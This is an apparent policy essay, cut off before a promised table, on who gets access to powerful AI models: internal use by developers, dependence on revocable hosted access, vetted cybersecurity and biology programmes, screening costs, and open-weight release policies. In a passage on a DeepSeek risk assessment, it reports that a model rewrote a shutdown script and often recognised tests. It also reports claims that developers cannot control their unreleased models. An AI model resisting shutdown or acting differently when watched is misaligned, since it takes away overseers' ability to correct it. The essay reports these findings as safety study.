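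The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims. Inc. Russia also notes that the characteristics of unreleased models are secret, so nobody can independently assess the danger. Some evidence of the models' abilities is public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. In the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute that the gap exists. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

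The developer gains most from internal use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic say their strongest coding models are now building themselves. If a model speeds up research, keeping it internal can widen its developer's lead over outsiders. Suppose a developer's internal model is six months ahead of what outsiders have and makes the developer's research 1.5 times as fast as theirs. Over the next year, the developer makes as much progress as outsiders would in 18 months, so its lead grows from six months to a year.

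When a model is restricted, the public is safer from criminals who would have misused it, and everyone can use a published proof. But the public also bears part of the risk of internal use without having a say in it. Mills counts the attack on Hugging Face among the incidents that unreleased models caused, and it happened without any customer misusing a model.

A developer also gains power from a model only to the extent that it can direct the model. If Mills's sources are right that their colleagues can't control these models, the companies have less power than the models' abilities imply, and the greater danger is that nobody controls the models. Careful internal use may be reasonable if a developer withholds a model because outsiders would misuse it, but if the model doesn't stay within its limits, that is also a reason to withhold it from the developer's own employees.

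Mills and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describe a compromise in which companies keep their full models internal and share the benefits with outsiders through products for business, science and mathematics. Claude Security already works roughly like this. Such products could spread much of the benefit, but they would do little to reduce the imbalance of power, because the companies would still choose which problems outsiders can use the models to solve.

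### Access that someone else can withdraw

Suppose a company lets everyone use its best model, charges very little and never refuses a reasonable request. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) gives a reason to think its users still lack something important.

Pettit starts from Sen's view that people can be free without making every choice themselves. If doctors respect an unconscious patient's wish to avoid a treatment, the patient's preference decides what happens although the patient does nothing. Pettit calls a preference "decisive" when the outcome follows from it in this way, and he sets two requirements for freedom:

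- **The preference must be decisive whatever its content.** If someone will stay in prison whatever they want, they don't become free by learning to like it.
- **It must be decisive without anyone's favour.** If someone gets their way only while a powerful person allows it, they don't become free by learning to flatter that person.

Pettit added the second requirement, and he defends it with the example of a ruler with a huge oil income who decides on a whim to look after his poorest subjects. They get food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals, and can decline any of it. Pettit denies that they have capability in Sen's sense, even though their prospects are very good, because everything depends on one man who is not bound to continue. If they also have to flatter his family and favourites to keep these benefits, most of us would find their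 situation repellent.

Pettit connects this to an old republican idea of freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if they never interfere. On this view, a wife with a powerful husband is unfree even if he happens to be kind.

Hosted access can create the same relationship. Imagine two clinics that use equally good medical models. Clinic A uses a hosted model whose provider may end the service at any time without giving a reason, although the chance of this happening this year is only 1%. Clinic B runs its own copy on an old computer that has a 5% chance of breaking down. Clinic B is more likely to lose access, so its access is less secure in Wolff and de-Shalit's sense. But a computer has no will of its own, so nobody at Clinic B needs to please it, while the director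 of Clinic A might think twice before criticising the provider in public.

The power to withdraw access isn't always domination. If a provider can cut off a security tester only for breaking a published rule, and must give reasons that the tester can challenge, its power is no longer arbitrary. Pettit's objection therefore applies to access that depends on the provider's discretion, but not to vetted access under fair rules.

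Sen did not accept the addition. Qizilbash notes in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* that Pettit presented his argument as a defence of Sen, but Sen took it as a serious objection. Sen answered by describing three versions of the life of a disabled person who needs help to leave her house.

| Situation | Sen's view | Republican view |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her | She is not free to go out | She is unfree |
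| Volunteers always help her, out of goodwill | She is free to go out | She is unfree, because she depends on their goodwill |
| Well-paid servants have to help her | She is free to go out | She is free |

The republican view treats the first two situations alike, although she is much better off with the volunteers. Sen is right that a theory should account for this difference. A hosted model that might disappear still lets a clinic treat patients today whom it couldn't treat without one. Qizilbash adds that the capability approach can also distinguish the second situation from the third if depending on goodwill damages her self-respect, and Nussbaum includes the social basis of self-respect among the central capabilities.

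It seems best to count the opportunity and the dependence separately. Pettit suggests that under normal conditions people should perhaps never give up capability for better prospects, but he concedes that accepting dependence may be better than starving. If a hosted model would save patients whom a weaker downloaded model would miss, a clinic should use the hosted one and try to get a better contract.

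### Why sharing may not spread power

Even if developers share their models widely, power can stay concentrated, because using a model also takes computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's products made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If a developer publishes a flaw-finding model and can afford to run a million copies, while a university can afford a thousand, the developer can still search a thousand times as much code.

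The developer also keeps its customers and data when it shares a system. Howard pointed out that Google learns from the people who use its services, improves its products and so attracts more users. One of Stead and Hobbs's examples is a developer that makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Sharing does take away the developer's power to refuse access, which matters a great deal to anyone it would have refused, but it doesn't make the parties equal.

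Wide access can also give power to small violent groups. Howard argued that most people are not "Bad Guys", and that society would be safer if all its experts used the strongest AI to find and counter threats. That is plausible for most software flaws, but not for a virus that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. If ten people can credibly threaten to release such a virus, they can override everyone else's choices, so sharing the capability that made the threat possible has concentrated power.

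The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, applies this idea to AI. Very capable AI could push a society out of the corridor by giving the state overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, or by giving private groups so much power that the state can no longer govern. If armed groups and rich companies can ignore the courts, poor people have no protection against them.

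Pettit's account of freedom supports this concern. He agrees with Sen that the police can serve a person's liberty by preventing street crime, even though the police are in control, provided the police would have to change their behaviour if it stopped matching what citizens want. The state therefore needs enough capability to protect people, and other institutions need enough to hold it in check. If the police have a model that investigates cybercrime, for instance, a court should have independent experts who can use an equally good model to examine how the police used theirs.

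### Measures of who holds power

A decision-maker can't measure power directly, but four questions about an AI capability are a reasonable substitute.

| Measure | What to find out | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Independent holders | How many organisations can use the capability without another's permission | Counting customers of one provider as separate holders |
| Gap between internal and public use | How many months the developer's staff use the capability before outsiders can | Starting from the public announcement instead of the first internal use |
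| Power to revoke | Who can withdraw access, for what reasons and with how much notice | Looking only at how rarely it happens |
| Power to inspect | Who outside the developer can examine the model and the records of its internal use | Accepting the developer's own summary |

The number of holders can mislead if one is much larger than the others. Economists have a standard correction for this when they study markets. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the holders' shares of the computing power available for the capability, the effective number of holders is

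*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Five equal holders give *N* = 5. If one of the five has 80% of the computing power and the others have 5% each, *N* is about 1.5. The formula assumes holders are independent, so two companies that answer to the same government should count as one holder when the danger is a political coup.

Each additional holder of a model is another place from which it can leak, so more holders aren't always better. If each has an independent 2% chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 4% with two holders, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty. For a capability that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands, it makes sense to have a few holders with opposing interests, who would notice and resist if one of them abused it. The risk of a leak matters much less for a capability that open models will have in a few months anyway.

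A decision-maker should measure the gap between internal and public use separately for each capability. Someone who has only Fable 5, for example, lacks the cybersecurity abilities of Mythos 5. Outsiders usually don't know when internal use began, so the developer has to disclose the date. According to Axios, the US federal government required no transparency from AI companies in April 2026.

Outside inspection of how a company uses its unreleased models is technically possible. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and can stop them quickly. An inspector with access to the same records could see who uses an unreleased model and for what. As long as only OpenAI can read those records, the system may protect the company from its models, but it does much less to protect other people from how the company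 uses them.

### Remedies that don't require full release

The simplest remedy is to apply restrictions to insiders as well. A developer can keep filters on for employees who don't need the blocked capability, log every use of an unfiltered model and require a second person to approve dangerous work. These measures address the second step towards a coup without giving outsiders new means of attack. The approver has to be free to refuse, so an executive's subordinate would be a poor choice.

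Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the most advanced systems with several different parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. This costs more, but it prevents one company's hidden loyalty or sudden withdrawal from disabling every critical system. The protection would be weaker if the providers rented computers from the same cloud company.

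Users with revocable access can get better terms. Clinic A's contract could require six months' notice, written reasons and help moving to another provider, with an exception for urgent danger. Pettit describes several ways citizens control a government without giving it orders, and two apply here. A government holds back when it fears how people will react, and so will a provider whose customers can easily leave. Rules can also make those who govern suffer from their own bad laws. If a provider's executives had to use the same filtered model as their customers, they would probably notice quickly when it blocked harmless work.

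Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share enough computing power and access to leading models to work at the frontier without joining a private company. Public and philanthropic money would pay for it, and companies would contribute. He admits that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. It would still let more people find faults in the companies' claims, and it could keep dangerous models under supervision. But if the companies could withdraw their models whenever the findings embarrassed them, the researchers would have little power over them. The commons would therefore need binding access agreements and some computing power of its own.

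Howard's more limited proposals are compatible with these remedies. He suggested that anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose the connection, and that the riskiest connections should undergo safety checks in advance. He also suggested that society should protect places such as chemical laboratories directly. If a hospital network or DNA printer is harder to attack, decision-makers have less reason to restrict the models that could attack it or to trust a few companies with the unrestricted versions.

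## Choosing who gets restricted access

A developer that restricts an AI capability must still decide who gets access to it. A hospital's security team and a gang planning to attack the hospital may both apply, and the restriction protects the hospital only if the developer can tell them apart. If the developer turns away too many defenders, those defenders may be worse equipped than attackers who use an open model.

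### Starting from the defenders

Differential access means giving defenders better access to a capability than attackers have. Its proponents object that developers usually ask how people could misuse a capability, without asking which defenders could use it safely. For cybersecurity, they recommend one of three approaches:

- Promote access if the capability is modest or open models already match it. The developer can publish the weights, and can offer subsidies or early access to defenders who would otherwise adopt the model slowly.
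- Manage access if the risk is higher. The developer checks who its users are, and gives more of the capability to those it has more reason to trust.
- Deny by default if the capability could give a poorly funded criminal the skill of a state. Only a few defenders get access, and the developer monitors them continuously.

The developer first rates the model's skill in each area of cybersecurity, from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-funded state's), and uses the highest score. It then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in open-source libraries, and lists the defenders who could achieve it. Finally, it rates each defender's maturity (how securely and competently the defender would use the model) and criticality (how much other people depend on the defender). Companies that make operating systems score high on both, so they have priority. So do power companies, which are critical but often lack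 the staff to use such a model. Skilled security researchers come next, because they can find flaws in software that many others use.

This scheme gives no score at which a developer should move from one approach to another. It also leaves open the difficult choice of whether to give early access to a power company with poor security. The company's importance is a reason to do so, but someone could steal its password and use the model for an attack. One solution is for the model's operator to use the model to test the company's defences, so that the company benefits without having access itself.

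### Starting from the AI system

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, classify AI systems instead of defenders.

| Tier | Purpose | Who can use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2 | Research and development | Users who register and identify themselves, with stricter checks for stronger systems | Open or gated |
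| 3 | Work at or near the limit of what AI can do | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not public |

They assign a system to a tier by its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of errors or misuse in its field (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). Each of these indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

*T* = max{ *T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S }

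This rule prevents a developer from putting a dangerous system in Tier 1 by calling it educational. But it can restrict a tool that only helps defenders. Suppose a small model reads a power station's logs for signs of an attack. Its capability and autonomy would place it in Tier 1, but Toh and Jain put any system for operational use in critical infrastructure in Tier 3. Under differential access, the developer would promote the same model, because power stations need it and attackers would gain little from it.

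Toh and Jain also measure breadth of access on a scale from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). They limit access to the broadest level that keeps the expected risk below a maximum set by a regulator. They give no value for that maximum, and their formula leaves out the benefits of access, so a cancer-research model and a toy with the same risk would get the same limit. The tiers don't specify which organisations should get vetted access, so a regulator would still need something like the ratings of maturity and criticality.

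### OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes

OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people who offered further proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found that leading models refused a lot of their requests.

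In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two new access tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some of the filters on general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI tested how often each model would respond to advanced requests, such as building an exploit from several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with its ordinary filters and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0% with Red access. Blue therefore gives almost no extra help with the most dangerous work, which is a good reason to make it easier to get than Red.

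OpenAI has since changed the details several times. By the time GPT-6 Cyber was available, the OpenAI help pages gave these conditions:

| Access | Who can apply | What OpenAI checks or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, for individuals | Adults with an eligible paid plan | Identity, and a physical security key for signing in |
| Blue, for organisations | Businesses and governments | The organisation, its skills and the defensive work it plans |
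| Red | Businesses, though a few individuals have it as an exception | Stronger verification and access controls |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations, with a separate approval | A verified security setup, and requests only from listed internet addresses |

OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could improve security for other people, a criterion that resembles the criticality rating. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Recipients may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

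OpenAI monitors how recipients use the models. Approval doesn't automatically include zero data retention, under which OpenAI wouldn't store a customer's requests. OpenAI doesn't explain on its Daybreak help pages what it records, how long it keeps the records or which employees can read them. Security testers have good reason to ask, because records of their work on unfixed flaws would be valuable to a thief.

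OpenAI's contract terms for Trusted Access for Cyber allow it to suspend or terminate a customer's access, without a refund, whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services or its business. It may also demand more documents or add conditions. A provider needs the power to cut off a suspected attacker immediately, but protecting "its business" is a much broader reason. This discretion creates the kind of dependence that Pettit objected to. OpenAI could reduce that dependence by keeping emergency suspensions but limiting permanent removal to breaches of published rules.

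### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

Access to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity functions is narrower because Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI promised in *Path to Astra* (2026) to allow advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers first and for Daybreak Blue users later. The general version has stronger filters and refuses more kinds of requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk.

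OpenAI has limited the expansion it promised. People with Blue access get fewer refusals from Astra only within an organisation that OpenAI has also approved for Red. Individuals with Blue access get the ordinary safeguards, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. These limits are consistent with caution about a Critical model, but independent defenders are still waiting for the access that OpenAI announced in September.

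OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company says these errors can interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially during long AI agent tasks.

OpenAI also has a financial interest in whom it approves. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. These sales give OpenAI a reason to help defenders, but also to prefer large customers to volunteers who maintain free software. An outside auditor could check for such a preference by comparing approval rates for applicants who do similar work but spend different amounts with OpenAI.

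### GPT-Rosalind and life science

OpenAI applies a similar approach to biology. In April 2026, it launched GPT-Rosalind, which helps life scientists review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

According to The Decoder, an organisation that wants access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. At launch, only business customers in the United States qualified. OpenAI also offers reviewed access to government and public-health teams, and supports trusted developers who use the model for diagnostics, medical countermeasures and early detection of outbreaks.

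Access to GPT-Rosalind depends much more on the institution than access to Daybreak Blue does. This is easier to justify in biology, where one misuse could kill many people and a laboratory's own safety staff can notice things that a provider can't. But "clear public benefit" is vague enough that two reviewers could disagree about a basic research project with no immediate medical use. Before a laboratory reorganises its work around the model, it should ask what OpenAI logs and on what grounds OpenAI can end access. Research questions can reveal an unpatented drug, and losing the model halfway through a project could waste months of work.

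### What screening can achieve

No check on applicants is perfect. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and professional information won't prevent all misuse. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a model, 100 of them are malicious, and a check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. The check would let through 10 malicious applicants and refuse 4,995 honest ones.

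| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 99,900 |
| Refused | 90 | 4,995 |
| Admitted | 10 | 94,905 |

The check reduces the share of users who are malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. But 98% of the people it refuses are honest, and ten of the 100 attackers still get in. Those ten are probably more skilled than the 90 who failed, since they knew how to pass.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *H* be the harm an admitted attacker would do, and let *h* be the loss from refusing an honest applicant, including the loss to people the applicant would have protected. The check prevents 90*H* of harm but causes 4,995*h* of loss, so it is worthwhile if *H* is more than about 56 times *h*. If each wrong refusal costs $2,000, the check is worthwhile when an average attacker would do more than about $111,000 of damage.

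A second check is harder to justify. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, it stops nine of the remaining ten attackers but refuses another 4,745 honest people. It is worth adding only if *H* is more than about 527 times *h*, or about $1.05 million on the same assumption. This supports light checks for Blue and heavier ones for a model that builds exploits. The second check must also test something the first did not. An attacker with a convincing stolen passport will probably pass another passport check, but may not be able to produce a signed contract to test a bank's network.

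If a capability could help someone start a pandemic, admitting even one attacker could be too great a risk, so the provider would do better to invite a few laboratories it can inspect than to take applications from anyone. For less dangerous capabilities, the provider should expect some attackers to get in and monitor use closely enough to find them.

### Who is left out

These errors affect some honest applicants more than others. An independent researcher can be as skilled as a company's employee but have no compliance department to vouch for them. OpenAI's rules confine most such researchers to Blue. At the August completion rates, GPT-5.6 Sol would have refused nearly all their requests for help with advanced exploits. Differential access recommends a separate authorisation for independent researchers, with technical controls on what they can do. A university or a software foundation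 could also let them work on its own secured computers, so the provider doesn't have to inspect each person's setup.

Schools, water utilities and small clinics are frequent targets of cyberattacks, and they often can't afford even basic security tools. Contract terms can also discourage them from seeking access. A customer of Trusted Access for Cyber must cover claims from third parties if anyone uses its credentials in breach of the programme's terms, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. A claim over a stolen password could force a clinic to close, whereas a large bank can insure itself against that risk.

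A small organisation may not need direct access. OpenAI's partner programme lets security companies build its models into their own products. A clinic could buy such a product and receive repairs instead of a list of flaws. It would still need someone to install the repairs and keep its equipment running, and these conversion factors determine whether access improves patients' care. The security company would also choose which clients to serve, so a public fund might have to pay for organisations that can't afford the product.

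### Sharing with poorer countries

The same problem exists between countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that rich countries and companies could share. The last column applies this distinction to a restricted capability.

| What is shared | Examples | Effect for a restricted capability |
|---|---|---|
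| Resources for developing AI | Computing power, data, training methods, skilled people | Most independence, but the recipient could build the dangerous capability itself |
| Access to AI systems | Applications, APIs, open models | Immediate use, and the provider can withdraw hosted access |
| Money | Part of companies' profits or of tax revenue | Little risk of misuse, but no direct help in finding flaws or designing vaccines |

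Some advocates of sharing AI widely want economic growth and better services in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to shape and regulate the technology themselves. Governments may also share AI to gain allies, win markets or persuade other countries to follow safety rules.

What is worth sharing depends on the motive. If the aim is better health care, a country may need only the medicines that a restricted model helped to discover. If the aim is self-determination, hosted access can make things worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them may be more vulnerable than before, and that a powerful state could coerce it by threatening to withdraw them. A government that shares AI to gain influence may want this dependence, so the recipient should insist on long notice before access is withdrawn and on help building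 its own skills.

Such programmes may be redundant for software that companies already sell almost everywhere, but this is less likely for restricted capabilities. Companies have an incentive to sell a chatbot to everyone. In January 2025, ChatGPT was unavailable in only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine, and Claude in nine member states and parts of Ukraine. But a restricted model reaches only the people the company approves. People in Kenya can use ChatGPT, for example, but they could not get GPT-Rosalind when it launched.

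Sharing can also increase danger by spreading harmful capabilities and by encouraging a country that is behind to join a race it might otherwise have avoided. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for development. They also point out that the United States shares satellite tracking data with other governments, including China's, because preventing collisions in orbit benefits everyone. Sharing software repairs has a similar benefit, since a flaw in a widely used program exposes hospitals in many countries. A provider could give a national emergency response team tested repairs and details of confirmed flaws without giving it the model that found the flaws.

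### Nationality, institution and purpose

A provider can restrict access by nationality, as happened under a June 2026 rule, but nationality is a poor criterion for stopping attackers. Suppose 30,000 of the 99,900 honest applicants in the screening example come from excluded countries. Even if all 100 attackers came from those countries too, the rule would exclude 300 honest people for each attacker it stopped, compared with about 56 for the check. In reality, some attackers come from other countries, and others can use a stolen identity.

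Nationality matters more when a foreign government could force a recipient to hand over its access, or when no court could punish misuse. Both problems depend on where an institution operates and who controls it, so being born in Iran doesn't make an engineer at a secured laboratory in Paris a greater risk. A provider can investigate where an employer operates and who controls it directly, instead of relying on an engineer's passport as evidence.

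An applicant's institution is better evidence that they can prevent theft and accidents than that they have good intentions. An institution can have secure computers, keep records and supervise its staff, and a provider can inspect all of this. But a respected company may employ a thief, and a government agency may want the model for attacks. Giving access only to large institutions also increases their power over everyone else. Where possible, the provider should require the security measures rather than a large institution, so that a small group can qualify by working in someone else's secure facility.

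An applicant's purpose is the criterion closest to the reason for restricting a dual-use capability, but it is also the easiest to lie about. The provider therefore needs evidence from someone other than the applicant. A penetration tester, whom a client hires to try to break into its systems, can supply the client's written permission listing the systems to be tested. The provider can confirm this with the client and limit the model's network access to those systems. A vaccine laboratory can supply its biosafety committee's approval of a particular project. Access can end when the permission or project does, and the recipient can apply again for the next one.

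## Whether to publish model weights

Publishing a model's weights needs stronger evidence of safety than offering hosted access, because everyone who downloads the files can keep them, change them and pass them on. With hosted access, a provider that approves the wrong security tester can close the tester's account.

### What the developer gives up

A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually disappeared, but copies still circulate.

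The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. A company that hosts its model may notice that a customer is preparing an attack and can warn the target. If researchers find a way around the hosted model's safeguards, the company can fix the safeguards for every user at once. A developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version, and attackers will keep using the old one.

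Published model weights don't include the filters that run outside the model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured how much protection is lost without them. DeepSeek paid for the study but had no control over its findings. When testers adapted their attacks to get past the model's own safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the kind of risk, and helped most in biology. In another test, the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. The model often recognised tests of this kind, so it might behave differently in real use.

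### What people gain from having the weights

With open weights, a hospital can analyse patients' records on its own computers without sending them to another company. A university can retrain the model for a language that the developer neglected. Researchers can examine the weights and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas a provider may change or retire a hosted model.

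Open weights also make users independent of the provider. During the July attack, Hugging Face tried Claude Fable 5 before turning to GLM-5.2, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that Fable 5's filters couldn't detect that the company was defending itself. Vetted access to an unfiltered model might have worked too, but only if Hugging Face had applied before the attack.

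Many of these benefits don't require the most dangerous capabilities. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' records doesn't need a model that can build exploits. Its need for privacy is therefore a good reason to publish some capable model, but not necessarily the one best at attacking computers.

### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, now including OpenAI. IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Palantir and the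 Linux Foundation also signed.

The signatories gave several reasons for supporting open weights:

- Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on a strong model without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task.
- Competition between developers, cloud companies and chip makers lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI.
- Customers can control their own data and avoid being locked in to one provider.
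- Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and more people can look for faults in an open model.
- Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Large American tech companies asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions", according to Townhall's *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington DC* (2026).

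Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells processors to people who run open models, and companies that build applications would pay less for the models inside them. This doesn't make their reasons wrong, and competition between developers does limit power. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But opposing a general ban, as they did, is much easier to defend than publishing every model. Their point about defenders is persuasive for software that people can repair quickly, but much less so for a model that could help someone make a new biological virus.

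### The value of waiting

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued early on, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They also argued that developers could achieve many of the aims of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers special access. Since then, Kimi K3 has completed an attack on a simulated company network.

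Waiting is valuable because a developer that wrongly withholds the weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are published. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value."

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Publishing it would bring benefits worth $100 million if it is safe and do $500 million of net harm if it is dangerous. The developer could first spend six months on tests that detect a dangerous model 60% of the time and never reject a safe one. The delay would reduce the benefits of a safe model by $10 million. In millions of dollars, the expected results are:

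- **Publish now:** 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40
- **Test first:** 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 500 = 61

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that the tests detect this, *H* the harm, and *c* the cost of delay if the model is safe. Testing first is better when

*pqH* > (1 − *p*)*c*

In the example, the left side is 30 and the right side is 9. The left side would be zero if the developer learned nothing by waiting, because *q* would be zero. So a developer that delays publication should say what it expects to find out and when it will decide. Otherwise a temporary restriction can easily become permanent, especially if the developer earns more by selling hosted access.

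Delaying the release of weights does less harm if the developer offers hosted access, since most people can use the model in the meantime. The developer can also learn what people might do with the weights by studying attempts to misuse the hosted service. The delay most affects those who need their own copy, such as a hospital that can't legally send its records elsewhere.

Waiting achieves less if someone else publishes an equally dangerous model. Let *r* be the chance that this happens anyway and does the same harm. The left side becomes *pq*(1 − *r*)*H*, so in the example waiting is worthwhile only if *r* is below 70%. This calculation somewhat understates the value of waiting. If a rival publishes, people can use the rival's model, so they lose less from the delay. Even a few months' delay also lengthens the defenders' head start.

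Each developer's choices also affect the chance that others will publish. If every developer publishes because it expects the others to, they will all be right. A developer with many users can give its rivals more reason to wait by announcing the conditions under which it will publish its own weights.

In *Beyond the Binary*, whose final version appeared in February 2026, Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly. They recommend a tiered approach, in which a developer makes a model more open only as far as its risk assessments and demonstrated safety justify. This is better than a fixed delay of, say, six months, which would hold back harmless models and then release dangerous ones that were no safer than before. But a developer still has to decide how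 much evidence is enough for each tier.

### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek built its reputation on open weights, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company would publish even its strongest models (AiF, *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, 2026). However, Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the documentation DeepSeek released with its V3.2 model in December 2025.

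On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but it now sets conditions for publishing them. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek asks whether the model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

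DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and leading closed models. It compares each area separately because a model with an ordinary overall score may still be unusually good at cyberattacks.

| Level | The model's ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
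| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards.

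DeepSeek approves hosting and downloading separately, so it may offer a model on its website and still withhold the weights. Whenever it considers releasing a model for download, it tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. For L2 models, it prioritizes safeguards that still work after publication, and removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few that do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

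The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. The people who test a model must be independent of the people who manage its release. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that DeepSeek plans to review the policy at least once a year.

For each risk, DeepSeek records its severity, likelihood, and uncertainty, what the model adds to the existing risk, and what it contributes to the cumulative total (程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). The last item could help with small increases in risk that add up, if the committee is willing to refuse a release because of the total.

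Outsiders will find it hard to check whether DeepSeek follows the policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. DeepSeek's model cards, the documents that accompany each release, will name the risks it assessed and give its reasons for publishing, but they may not show how large a safety margin it found.

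### Where the comparison goes wrong

DeepSeek's three levels depend on what other developers have released, so they don't directly measure danger. Suppose we could score a model's ability to help with biological attacks from 0 to 100, and experts agreed that anything above 70 was dangerous. The table shows how DeepSeek's levels would apply in three situations.

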